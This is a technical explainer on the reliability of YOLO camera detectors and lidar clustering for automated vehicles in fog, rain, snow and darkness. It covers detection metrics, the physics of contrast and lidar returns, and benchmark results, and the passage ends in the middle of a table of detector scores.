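# Reliability of YOLO-style object detectors and lidar clustering in low visibility

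## How camera detectors and lidar clustering produce a list of obstacles

An automated vehicle needs a list of the things it could hit, with each one's position and rough size and, where possible, its class and speed. Many vehicles use both cameras and lidar to build this list. A neural network draws boxes around known kinds of object in the camera images. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of such networks. The lidar measures distance with laser pulses, collecting thousands of points from the surfaces around the vehicle, and a clustering algorithm groups neighbouring points into objects. Fog, rain, snow and darkness impair the two methods differently because of how each one works.

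Both methods are part of a driving stack, the chain of software that turns sensor data into driving commands. Student racing teams publish detailed descriptions of theirs. In Formula Student Driverless, a competition that began in 2017, university teams build cars that drive themselves around an unfamiliar track between a row of blue cones and a row of yellow ones. *The Autonomous Software Stack of the FRED-003C* (Demeter, Puskás and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hungarian team's car, whose stack has four parts. State estimation works out where the car is and how it is moving. Perception turns camera images and lidar points into a list of cones. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering angle and throttle.

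These cars detect only cones. A road vehicle with the same layout might instead encounter a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 20 m ahead.

### The camera path

Before YOLO, detectors ran a classifier over many patches of an image, and one such pipeline, R-CNN, needed more than 40 seconds per image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced this search with a single pass through one network, which processes 45 images per second. The image is resized to 448 by 448 pixels and divided into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the centre of a pedestrian is responsible for detecting her. Each cell outputs two candidate boxes. A box consists of four numbers for position and size and a fifth, which later writers call objectness, for whether the box holds an object and how well it fits. The cell also outputs 20 class probabilities, which estimate how likely an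 object, if present, is to be each kind of object in the training images, such as a person, car or dog. Objectness times class probability gives the confidence score. With an objectness of 0.8 and a person probability of 0.9, the pedestrian's box scores 0.72. This calculation does not guarantee that 72% of boxes with that score are correct detections.

Every image therefore yields 98 boxes, most of them on empty road or sky. The detector first deletes all boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates, which occur because neighbouring cells often box the same person. It keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit. It repeats this with the next highest-scoring box still left until none remain unchecked.

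Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the pedestrian's best box is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall. A duplicate shifted 2 pixels to the side shares 900 square pixels with it out of 1,100, an IoU of 0.82. A duplicate shifted 5 pixels shares 750 out of 1,250, an IoU of 0.60.

Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO26 models, sets its online demonstration to a score threshold of 0.25 and an overlap limit of 0.70 by default. With that limit, the closer duplicate is removed but the other remains, so the list contains two pedestrians where there is one. Lowering the limit to 0.50 removes the remaining duplicate. But it would also delete the box around a real second person standing half behind the first if their boxes overlap by 0.60, and the planner would then receive only one person to avoid.

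### Counting misses and phantoms

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a hand-drawn box by a required IoU, most often 0.5. Any other box counts as a phantom, meaning a reported object that does not exist, and a real object without a correct box counts as a miss. A box of the right size that sits half a width to one side of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.33, so at the 0.5 threshold the box is a phantom and the pedestrian is a miss, even though a vehicle would probably brake for that box.

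Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. For example, a detector might output seven boxes in a small test with five pedestrians. The boxes with scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.58 and 0.30 are correct. Those with scores of 0.66, 0.35 and 0.12 match no real object, and the fifth pedestrian gets no box at any score.

| Score threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | Phantoms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
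|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.25 finds two more people but also adds two false detections. Lowering it further to 0.10 adds another false detection and finds no more people, because no threshold can recover a person for whom the network produced no box.

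Average precision summarizes this sweep in one number. As the threshold falls, recall rises in steps of 0.2, and precision at the first four steps is 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.67. The detector never reaches the fifth step, which counts as zero, so the mean of the five values is 0.68. If the same detector has an average precision of 0.50 for bicycles, its mean over the two classes is 0.59. Researchers call this mean mAP50, where 50 refers to the required overlap of 50%. However, a vehicle runs its detector at one threshold, and two detectors with equal mAP50 can miss quite different numbers of pedestrians at that threshold.

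Many recent papers report a stricter figure than mAP50 on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. This figure is an average over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so it is well below mAP50 for the same detector.

### From the 2015 network to YOLO26

Each cell in the original YOLO grid could report only one class, so the network could miss one of two small objects whose centres fell in the same cell. Redmon and colleagues reported that it struggled with small objects in groups. YOLOv2 (2016) introduced anchors, which are preset box shapes that the network adjusts to fit each object. YOLOv3 made predictions at several scales, and YOLOv8 removed the anchors.

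Ultralytics' *Get Started* page lists YOLO26 as the company's latest released model family. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, it evaluates 8,400 candidate positions from three grids with cells of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. Ultralytics documents the output for each position as four numbers describing the box and one score per class. There is no longer a separate objectness score, so the class score also indicates whether an object is present.

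Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is optional in YOLO26 because the network has two heads and only one needs it. A head is the last layers of the network, which turn its internal features into boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to how each head is trained. In training, the one-to-many head may match up to ten candidates to one pedestrian, so in use it produces duplicates that NMS must remove. The one-to-one head may match only one candidate, so it learns to output one box per person, with at most 300 boxes per image. YOLOv10 introduced this pairing in 2024. Both heads still need a score threshold.

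Jocher and colleagues present the one-to-one head as the default. In the company's current documentation, the default is the one-to-many head with NMS, unless the user turns NMS off, because that head is slightly more accurate. On COCO's stricter mAP, it scores 40.9 against 40.1 for the smallest model and 57.5 against 56.9 for the largest. The gap is small, but the same trained weights can produce different obstacle lists depending on this setting. Some embedded processors cannot run the one-to-one head, so the export software switches to the one-to-many head. An engineer who quotes a published figure for a vehicle ought to check which head the vehicle runs.

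YOLO26 also changes how the network is trained on very small objects, such as distant pedestrians. Jocher and colleagues point out that under the usual training scheme, an object smaller than the finest grid cell may have no candidate position inside its box, in which case the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 enlarges such boxes when selecting candidates but keeps the true box as the target.

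### The lidar path

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels to the pedestrian and back, so her distance is d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. At 20 m the delay is about 133 nanoseconds. Demeter and colleagues report a range uncertainty of 2–3 cm for their sensor, which implies that it times the echo to within about a fifth of a nanosecond. The distance and the direction of the beam fix one point in space, and a full sweep of the surroundings produces a set of these points, called a point cloud.

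The number of those points that land on the pedestrian depends mostly on the spacing of the beams. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 1° apart vertically, the gaps at 20 m are 7 cm and 35 cm, so about 35 points land on a person half a metre wide and 1.7 m tall. Kabzan, Valls and colleagues (2019), in *AMZ Driverless*, found vertical resolution the most important property when choosing a lidar for their Zurich racing car, because it limits the number of echoes per cone and therefore the distance at which the car can detect one.

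The software then corrects the point cloud for the car's movement during the rotating lidar's sweep, shifting each point to where it would have been at a single instant. Next, it removes the ground, because the road surface would otherwise join the pedestrian to the kerb and to every parked car. This step tends to remove too many points. Demeter and colleagues lose many near the base of each cone and have to restore them by fitting a cylinder around the remaining points. Ground removal could delete the points on a pedestrian's feet in the same way.

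The clustering algorithm groups the remaining points that lie close together and treats isolated points as noise. The pedestrian becomes a cluster centred 20 m ahead, half a metre wide and a little under 1.7 m tall. The algorithm does not assign a class to the cluster and needs no training images.

Racing teams also filter the clusters to keep only cones. Demeter and colleagues test each cluster for size, shape, symmetry and density of points. Nekkah, Janus and colleagues (2020), in *The Autonomous Racing Software Stack of the KIT19d*, discard clusters whose points spread too widely. They also discard clusters with close neighbours, because they assume that cones usually stand about 3.5 m apart. *Lightweight LiDAR-Based Cone Detection Framework Using Random Forest for Formula Student Driverless* (2026) instead describes a public tool for labelling clusters and training a random forest on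 them, which is a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees. It is meant for cars without a graphics processor. Because all these filters are tuned to cones, any of them would probably discard the pedestrian.

### From detections to a path

Lidar clustering locates an object to within centimetres but does not identify its class, so Demeter and colleagues combine it with YOLO boxes, which give a class and a direction but no distance. They project the centre of each cluster into the camera image. If the centre falls inside a YOLO box, the software gives the cluster the colour of the cone in that box. If it falls in the image but outside every box, the software deletes the cluster as a false detection. Outside the camera's view, the software relies on lidar alone.

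On a road vehicle, the merged detections go to a tracker, which keeps a record of each object, called a track. The tracker predicts where the pedestrian should be in the next frame, matches the prediction to the nearest suitable detection and corrects the track. Repeated corrections give her speed and heading, which a single frame does not contain. Tracking also helps filter out phantoms, because a false box that appears once seldom reappears at the predicted position.

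Racing cars can use a simpler method because cones don't move and, as Nekkah and colleagues note, the competition has no moving obstacles. Their car stores cones in a map and uses a cone to correct its own position only after detecting it more than once with the same colour.

The planner uses that map or those tracks. For a racing car, it joins the midpoints between blue and yellow cones into a centreline and computes the highest speed the tyres allow along it. For the pedestrian, a planner would extend her track a few seconds ahead, keep the vehicle's path clear of it, and slow down if it cannot.

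Sensor range limits these systems more than processing time does. On the KIT19d, clustering took about 3.2 ms and image processing 10.3 ms, and every module finished within 50 ms, the time a car at 70 km/h takes to travel about a metre. Kabzan and colleagues estimate that their car needs track data at least two seconds ahead to reach its full potential. At 80 km/h that is more than 40 m, beyond the range of its sensors. *The Software Stack That Won the Formula Student Driverless Competition* (Alvarez, Denner and colleagues, 2022) reports reliable cone recognition at around 35 m. A racing team can get round this limit by mapping the track on the first lap, but a map made in advance won't show a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

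### Recognising and grouping

A detector recognises the classes in its training data. COCO has a class for people but none for wooden pallets, so a network trained on COCO will either ignore a pallet in the road or label it as something else. Newer models loosen this restriction. Jocher and colleagues describe YOLOE-26, a variant that accepts class names as typed text or example pictures and can fall back on a large built-in vocabulary. An operator can add "pallet" without retraining, but someone has to anticipate that pallets might be in the road.

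Lidar clustering reports anything that reflects enough light and stands clear of the ground, including pedestrians, bushes and clouds of exhaust, because it is not limited to a fixed list of object classes. It may merge two people walking arm in arm into one object, and it may miss a pallet if ground removal classifies it as road.

What a stack can miss therefore depends on how it combines camera detections and lidar clusters. The Hungarian car deletes any cluster that the camera could have confirmed but did not, which makes sense where only cones matter. Nekkah and colleagues use a camera network to check lidar proposals in a similar way, and they give human legs as an example of a false positive that it has to reject. On a street, the same rule would delete a pedestrian whom the lidar had found but the camera detector had missed. Keeping every unmatched cluster avoids this but makes the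 vehicle brake for bushes. Kabzan and colleagues built their camera and lidar paths so that either could find the cones without the other, and sensor failures during their testing seasons confirmed the need for this.

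## What fog, rain, snow and darkness do to the signal

Separate camera and lidar paths protect a vehicle only if they don't fail together. Fog weakens both because both depend on light, visible for the camera and near-infrared for the lidar. Fog droplets remove some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the sensor and scatter other light into the sensor.

### Visibility and contrast

Visibility V is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 5%. It depends on the extinction coefficient β, the fraction of the remaining light that the air removes per metre, so a share exp(−βd) survives a distance d. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives β = ln(20)/V, or roughly 3/V. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses this relation to set the fog in a simulated driving dataset, with coefficients of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.018 per metre for visibilities of 50, 100 and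 about 165 m.

Some models use a lower contrast threshold. The fog formula that *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) applies to lidar puts β near 3.9/V, about what a 2% threshold would give. Two papers can therefore report the same visibility, such as 50 m, for fogs of different density.

By day, the light that reaches a camera pixel through fog has two parts. One comes from the object and shrinks to a share t = exp(−βd). The other, airlight, is daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera, and it grows with distance. Koschmieder's law adds the two:

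I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog itself.

If the pedestrian stands 25 m ahead in fog with V = 50 m, then t = exp(−1.5), or 0.22. In clear air, her dark coat has a brightness of 20 and the pale wall just behind her has a brightness of 120. The fog has a brightness of 200. Through the fog, the coat measures 160 and the wall 182, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 22. Airlight adds the same amount to both values and cancels out of the difference, which gives the contrast law C = C0·exp(−βd), where C0 is the contrast in clear air. Software can stretch the 22 levels back to 100, but this amplifies the image noise by the same factor.

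### Darkness, glare and dirt

That noise matters most at night. A pixel that collects N photons on average has a random error of about √N. The error is 1% for 10,000 photons in daylight and 10% for 100 photons at night, before the camera's electronics add their own noise. A 5% difference in brightness between a coat and its background is therefore larger than a single pixel's noise by day but smaller at night, though averaging over many pixels reduces the noise.

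A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. The camera that Panwar and colleagues simulate has 1,280 pixels across a 100° view, so a person half a metre wide appears about 13 pixels wide at 20 m. If the car turns at 20° per second, a 30-millisecond exposure blurs the person by nearly 6 pixels, almost half their width.

Fog degrades a camera image more at night than the same fog does by day. Where headlights are the only source of light, the light has to cross the fog twice, so at 25 m only 5% of it gets through instead of 22%. The droplets also scatter the headlight beam back into the lens. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes the resulting veil of light over the image, along with halos around street lamps and oncoming headlights. A low sun has a similar effect in clear air. It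 saturates the pixels around it, and light scattered inside the lens lowers the contrast of the rest of the image, for near and distant objects alike.

Water and dirt on the lens can obscure the image even when the air is clear. A raindrop blurs one patch, and ice or packed snow can block the whole view. The drop moves with the car, so the blurred patch can cover a nearby pedestrian for many frames in a row.

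### The lidar return

A lidar brings its own light, so darkness does it no harm. Sunlight is the greater nuisance, because it adds background noise at the receiver. But the laser pulse has to cross the fog in both directions. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give a range equation for the received power P, which for one sensor in uniform fog reduces to:

P ∝ ρ·exp(−2βR)/R²

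Here ρ is the target's reflectivity and R is its distance. The narrow beam lands almost entirely on the target, which scatters the light widely, so the share that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance.

For the pedestrian at 25 m in fog with V = 50 m, exp(−2βR) is exp(−3), so the lidar receives 5% of its clear-air return while the camera keeps 22% of its contrast. The same calculation for other fogs and distances gives:

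| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 25 m | Lidar return left at 25 m | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar return left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 64% | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 47% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |

These percentages do not make the camera the better sensor in fog, because a lidar can lose most of its signal and still detect a surface if the return was strong enough to begin with. It reports a distance wherever the received signal rises above a detection threshold, which its electronics set a little above the background noise. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) lists the clear-air range of the Velodyne HDL-64 lidar as 120 m for a surface that reflects 80% of the light and 50 m for one that reflects 10%. At 25 m, the bright surface therefore returns (120/25)², or 23 times the detectable minimum,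 and the dark one returns 4 times the minimum. Fog that leaves 5% of each return reduces them to 1.15 and 0.2 times the minimum, so the lidar just detects the bright surface and misses the dark one. Solving the equation for distance gives a maximum range in this fog of about 26 m for the bright surface and 17.5 m for the dark one.

A camera detector needs enough contrast to find the outline of a person, often against a background of similar brightness. Visibility only describes whether a large dark object stands out at all against the sky. A grey coat in front of wet asphalt might have a contrast of 20% in clear air and under 5% at 25 m in this fog. At night the camera also loses most of its light, but by day it may still pick out a dark coat against a pale wall at a distance where the lidar no longer detects it.

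A more powerful laser would help, but eye-safety rules limit the energy of the pulse. Extra power also helps less in fog. Ten times the power would increase the bright surface's range from 120 m to 380 m in clear air, but only from 26 m to 38 m in fog with V = 50 m.

### Echoes from the fog

Droplets also reflect part of the pulse straight back to the lidar, which is called backscatter. Most of this light comes from nearby fog. When V is 50 m, a metre of fog at a distance of 5 m sends about 275 times as much light back to the receiver as a metre of fog at 25 m, because the light spreads less and crosses less fog on the way. Backscatter is weaker at very short distances, where the receiver's field of view does not yet overlap the beam, so the fog signal peaks close to the sensor and then falls with distance. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) includes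 this overlap in its lidar equation as a "crossover function".

If the fog's peak is higher than the pedestrian's echo, a lidar that reports one point per beam reports the fog. It might measure 4 m instead of 25 m, so it loses a point on the pedestrian and gains a false one in front of the car. Li and colleagues recorded this effect with a dark board 15 m away. In dense fog the measured distance was far too short, and it rose towards 15 m as the fog thinned.

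Raising the threshold removes fog echoes but also weak echoes from real objects. Bijelic and colleagues concluded that the threshold should vary with distance, since the strongest clutter lies close to the sensor. Another remedy is to use a lidar that reports several echoes per pulse, such as the strongest and the last. Light from a solid object arrives after light from the fog in front of it, so the last echo is more likely to come from the object. Relying on the last echo fails when the object's echo is below the threshold, or when the beam misses a pedestrian and continues to the wall behind her.

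### Lidars in a fog chamber

The best-known measurements come from a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, where the research institute Cerema produces fog of known visibility. In a 2018 study, Bijelic and colleagues at the carmaker Daimler tested two Velodyne and two Ibeo lidars there, all operating at 905 nanometres (nm). A person carried boards half a metre square, with reflectivities of 5%, 50% and 90%, along the sensors' main line of view. The researchers recorded the greatest distance at which each lidar still detected a point on the board. When visibility was below 40 m, this distance was well under 25 m for every sensor, even with the 90% board, which they judged too short for an emergency stop.

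The range equation gives nearly the same distance, about 22 m for a bright surface at V = 40 m. A pedestrian would probably disappear at a shorter distance. The boards were wet and faced the sensors squarely, so they may have reflected some light like mirrors, and Bijelic and colleagues treat the distances measured with the boards as an upper bound.

Reporting the last return instead of the strongest recovered more of the street scene in the chamber but barely changed the distance at which the boards disappeared. Higher laser power extended the range, but the Velodyne's automatic power control averaged only level 5 of 7 in bad conditions, possibly because strong echoes from nearby fog triggered a reduction in power. Using multiple echoes and adjusted thresholds together added a few metres of range.

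How much fog impaired the sensors depended on droplet size as well as visibility. At a visibility of about 13 m, fog with small droplets impaired all the sensors more than fog with large droplets did. In thinner fog, the difference vanished or reversed.

Li and colleagues tested a newer Velodyne, the Ultra Puck, in the same chamber but reversed the procedure. They left each target in place and let the fog clear from V = 10 m until the lidar measured the correct distance. At 15 m, one beam aimed at the 5% board measured correctly only once V reached 77 m. Two traffic signs, which reflect light back towards its source, were fully detectable at the same distance when V was 15 m.

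A dummy pedestrian fell between these extremes. At 15 m, its lower half barely appeared in the point cloud when visibility was 40 m, but the whole figure appeared when visibility was 80 m. Li and colleagues' fitted model suggests that lidar needs visibility of about 135 m to detect the darkest surfaces at 25 m, though the model's average error for such surfaces exceeds 20 m. When a driver can still see cars 100 m away, the lidar could therefore miss dark clothing at 25 m.

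### Recording the whole waveform

Both chamber studies used lidars that convert the received signal into one or a few distances and discard the rest. A full-waveform lidar keeps the whole signal, so a faint echo from a pedestrian remains in the data even if the fog returned a stronger one. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how much the usual conversion loses. Their lidar counts photons in 700 one-nanosecond time slots for each beam direction, each corresponding to 15 cm of distance. They parked one to three vehicles 10–20 m away, blew artificial fog in front of them and recorded 7,527 frames. They took the true position of each surface from scans of the same scenes without fog.

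They grouped the recordings by how much of the vehicles' clear-air echo remained. In the hardest group, with less than 40% left, the true surface produced the strongest peak in only 11.6% of the beams aimed at a vehicle and ranked among the three strongest in 34.9%. Even in the easiest group, with at least 70% left, the true surface was not among the three strongest peaks in about one beam in eight. A 60% loss is not extreme, since uniform fog with V of about 100 m would cause it for a vehicle at 15 m.

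Software may not be able to recover the other 65% of beams in the hardest group. Ikeda and colleagues marked the true position even where the foggy signal contained no peak near it, so some of the "lost" echoes may be too weak to separate from noise. They have not yet published results for any recovery method. The dataset also contains only machine-made fog and nearby vehicles, and far fewer beams hit a pedestrian than a car.

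### Rain, snow, spray and dust

Rain blocks less light than fog for the same amount of water. A raindrop 1 mm across holds as much water as a million fog droplets 10 micrometres across, but blocks only as much light as ten thousand of them. Srivastav and Mandal modelled a 905 nm lidar in rain of 7 and 25 mm per hour and found modest losses at both rates. They consider false points from individual drops the greater problem.

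Recordings from real rain support this, though the pattern of false points depends on the sensor. In *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023), a 905 nm lidar in heavy rain produced scattered noise points and weaker echoes. A second lidar on the same trip produced noise points close together, which a clustering algorithm could more easily mistake for an object. Rain also leaves a film of water on objects. As Li and colleagues explain, this film darkens most surfaces, so a soaked coat returns less light than a dry one.

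Researchers can control rain more closely on a test track. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) uses recordings made under sprinklers at 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour, with measured drop sizes and visibility. The heaviest rain covered only 28 m, so the recordings cannot show how a sensor performs through 100 m of it.

Yan and Bengtsson note that falling snow makes the brightness of an image fluctuate and hides the edges of objects. Each flake in a lidar's beam can also return its own echo. In the spray from a lorry's tyres, fine mist weakens the beam as fog does, larger drops return separate echoes as rain does, and the whole plume travels along the road with the lorry.

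Dust can hide an obstacle completely. Bijelic and colleagues cite earlier field recordings in which laser sensors detected a dust cloud and missed what was behind it. One of the Ibeo lidars they tested was built for combine harvesters, with a modified lens and tinted cover to cope with dust. It produced less clutter in fog than the standard version, but its maximum range was 120 m instead of 200 m.

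### Other wavelengths

Most automotive lidars work at 905 nm and most of the others at 1550 nm. The eye absorbs the longer wavelength before it reaches the retina, so safety rules allow a stronger pulse. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) reports that 1550 nm lidars appear to perform better in heavy fog because of this extra power. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) concludes the opposite, based on earlier comparisons in which 905 nm lidar measured 60% farther in fog and twice as far in rain of 25 mm per hour. Water absorbs over 100 times more light at 1550 nm than at 905 nm, and snow reflects about 97% less.

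The disagreement seems to be mostly about power. Extinction in fog is nearly the same at both wavelengths, with a difference of about 2% by the formula that Srivastav and Mandal use. A 1550 nm lidar can therefore gain range in fog only by using the stronger pulse that the rules permit, and dense fog cancels most of that gain. Snow reflects 1550 nm light weakly, which should reduce false echoes from flakes but also make a snow-covered car harder to detect.

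Radar avoids most of the problem because its waves are much longer. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 4 mm, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens the signal, and Panwar and colleagues leave the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so they weaken the signal and send back echoes of their own. In Srivastav and Mandal's model, radar loses slightly more power than lidar in rain, though neither loses much. The long wavelength also makes radar's angular resolution coarse. A recent automotive radar separates directions about 1° apart, which is 44 cm at 25 m, so the pedestrian fills roughly one cell. A lidar with beams 0.1° apart puts about eleven points across her in clear air.

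## How much accuracy YOLO detectors lose in bad weather and at night

The contrast that remains in fog is not enough to predict whether a detector will find a pedestrian. A nearby car can remain detectable with a fifth of its contrast left, while a small figure against a similar background may become undetectable much sooner. Researchers therefore measure the loss of accuracy directly, by running detectors on images of bad weather. Their results differ on which conditions are worst and which detector performs best, largely because the tests measure different things.

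### Five detectors trained on clear days

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness after training them only on clear daytime images. The 12,424 training images came from BDD100K, a large collection of American dashcam video. The test images came from ACDC, a collection of bad-weather driving scenes recorded mainly in Switzerland. The detectors had to find cars, buses, trucks and people.

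Three of the detectors were YOLO models: the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, a descendant of R-CNN, first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. The fifth, DETR, uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part.

YOLO11m had the highest mAP50 in clear weather, 0.68 on BDD100K images held back from training. Its results in the other conditions were as follows, with each loss given relative to the clear-weather score:

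| Condition | mAP50, four classes | Loss, four classes | Loss, cars | Loss, people | Recall, cars | Recall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 0.69 | 0% | 1% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Rain | 0.52 | 24% | 6% | 24% | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Snow | 0.52 | 24% | 0% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Night | 0.32 | 54% | 22% | 35% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

At night YOLO11m missed about 530 of 829 people, or 64%. In clear weather it missed 45%, many of them probably small or partly hidden. Its precision for people hardly changed, from 0.75 in clear weather to 0.74 at night, so darkness mainly made it miss more people. Its precision for cars fell from 0.85 to 0.69, so nearly a third of the cars it reported at night either weren't there or had badly placed boxes.

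The overall night loss of 54% depends heavily on a few large vehicles. mAP50 gives every class the same weight, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m found five of the trucks, and its average precision for trucks fell from 0.63 to 0.06. For cars and people alone, the average loss is 27% at night, 14% in rain, 5% in fog and 4% in snow.

Buses also account for much of the loss in rain and snow, where their average precision fell by 52% and 58%. Some of that loss may not be due to weather, because Swiss buses look different from American ones.

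All five detectors did worst at night:

| Detector | mAP50, clear | mAP50, mean of four conditions | Share kept | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.44 | 73% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.50 | 75% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.51 | 75% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.45 | 80% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.19 | 69% | 63% |

Mahin and colleagues rank Faster R-CNN as the most robust detector because it kept the largest share of its clear-weather score. But that score was lower than YOLO11m's, and YOLO11m still had the higher mAP50 at night, 0.32 against 0.28. Faster R-CNN found more of the cars at night, 69% against 60%, but it also made many more false detections, and only 18% of the cars it reported were real. A planner that received these detections would brake constantly unless a higher score threshold or a tracker removed most of the false ones.

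### Why fog appeared harmless

YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, which the study records as a 0% loss because its formula counts any gain as zero. Pedestrian detection got worse, but this doesn't show in the average because a 0.065 fall in average precision for people was cancelled out by a 0.071 rise for buses. The fog images contain 238 people but only 23 buses, so each bus found or missed changes bus recall by more than four percentage points. Fewer than 40% of the buses YOLO11m reported in fog were real.

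The clear and foggy images also differ in traffic and location. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each, and the foggy ones just over four. In denser traffic, cars hide one another and more of them are far away, so the clear images are probably harder for reasons unrelated to weather. This would make the loss look smaller than it is, both in fog and in the other three conditions, which also average four to five cars per image. The move from American to Swiss streets probably makes the loss look larger, because it would lower the scores even in clear weather. The study cannot separate these two effects from that of the weather.

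Nobody controlled the density of the fog, and the study does not report visibility. Thin fog might hardly affect the detection of nearby cars, so a score of 0.69 on ACDC is weak evidence of how well a detector would work in fog with V = 50 m.

Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, found the same pattern with the older YOLOv5. Their basic model scored an mAP of 0.47 in clear weather and 0.51 in fog. They too took the clear and foggy test images from different collections, so the result does not confirm that fog is harmless.

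A fairer test would compare clear and bad weather on the same streets. ACDC could support this because it includes clear-weather images that correspond to its bad-weather ones, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *XWOD*, but Mahin and colleagues used BDD100K for their clear baseline. They also list 1,661 rain images and do not explain why this is more than the roughly 1,000 that ACDC has for each condition.

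### Adding weather until detection fails

Software can keep the scene fixed and change only the weather. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, took 100 ordinary photographs, 60 of them from dashcams, and added an artificial effect such as fog in steps of 2.5% until the detector's output changed. For a photograph x and a detector M, the first-failure coefficient is the lowest strength i at which this happens:

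FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }

Here φ(x, i) is the photograph with the effect added at strength i. The output counts as changed if the detector assigns a different class or if the new box no longer overlaps the original one closely enough. If fog first changes the result at a strength of 60%, the photograph scores 0.60. A detector's overall result is the average over all photographs and seven effects:

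| Effect | YOLO11s | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| Fog | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Sun flare | 52.7% | 84.4% |
| Rain | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| Brightness | 25.0% | 100% |
| Shadow | 19.5% | 51.2% |
| Snow | 15.1% | 36.5% |
| Average | 43.5% | 71.9% |

The older YOLOv5s averaged 43.0%, so several generations of development made almost no difference on this measure. Faster R-CNN led in every condition, but more than a third of its advantage over YOLO11s came from artificial brightening alone.

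Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70% fog. That limit seems too generous, because 70% is the average strength at which the detector first fails, so it has already failed on many photographs in lighter fog. For YOLO11s in fog, the standard deviation was 27.5 percentage points around an average of 61%, so some photographs failed at about half the average strength. A safety limit would have to be set where very few photographs fail and be given in physical units, but Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that nobody has yet matched their fog scale to visibility in metres.

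The artificial weather is also imperfect. In the snow test, all the detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first 2.5% step, then rose again as the snow thickened. Real snowfall is unlikely to cause this pattern, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software that draws the snow. The very low first-failure results for snow may therefore be partly due to that initial drop.

The results for darkness conflict most with those from road images. Darkness reduced YOLO11s's accuracy the least of the effects tested, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can operate effectively at night. On ACDC, however, night caused the largest loss for every detector. Dimming a daytime photograph lowers its pixel values but leaves the image clean and sharp. A real night image also has photon noise, motion blur and headlight glare, which are likely to do more harm than low brightness itself.

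### Measured fog and rain in a test hall

Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, recorded camera images and lidar points in a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, using real water droplets under measured conditions. They filled the hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 m, then let the fog clear until visibility reached 100 m. They also produced rain at five rates from 20 to 100 mm per hour. A car, a ball and a pedestrian dummy stood at distances of 5 to 50 m.

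They then ran two detectors trained on COCO: YOLO11x, the largest YOLO11 model, and DETR. They recorded the confidence score for the dummy and ignored boxes that scored below 0.5. A dash marks no detection above that threshold:

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | – | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | – | 0.87 |
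| Fog, V = 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
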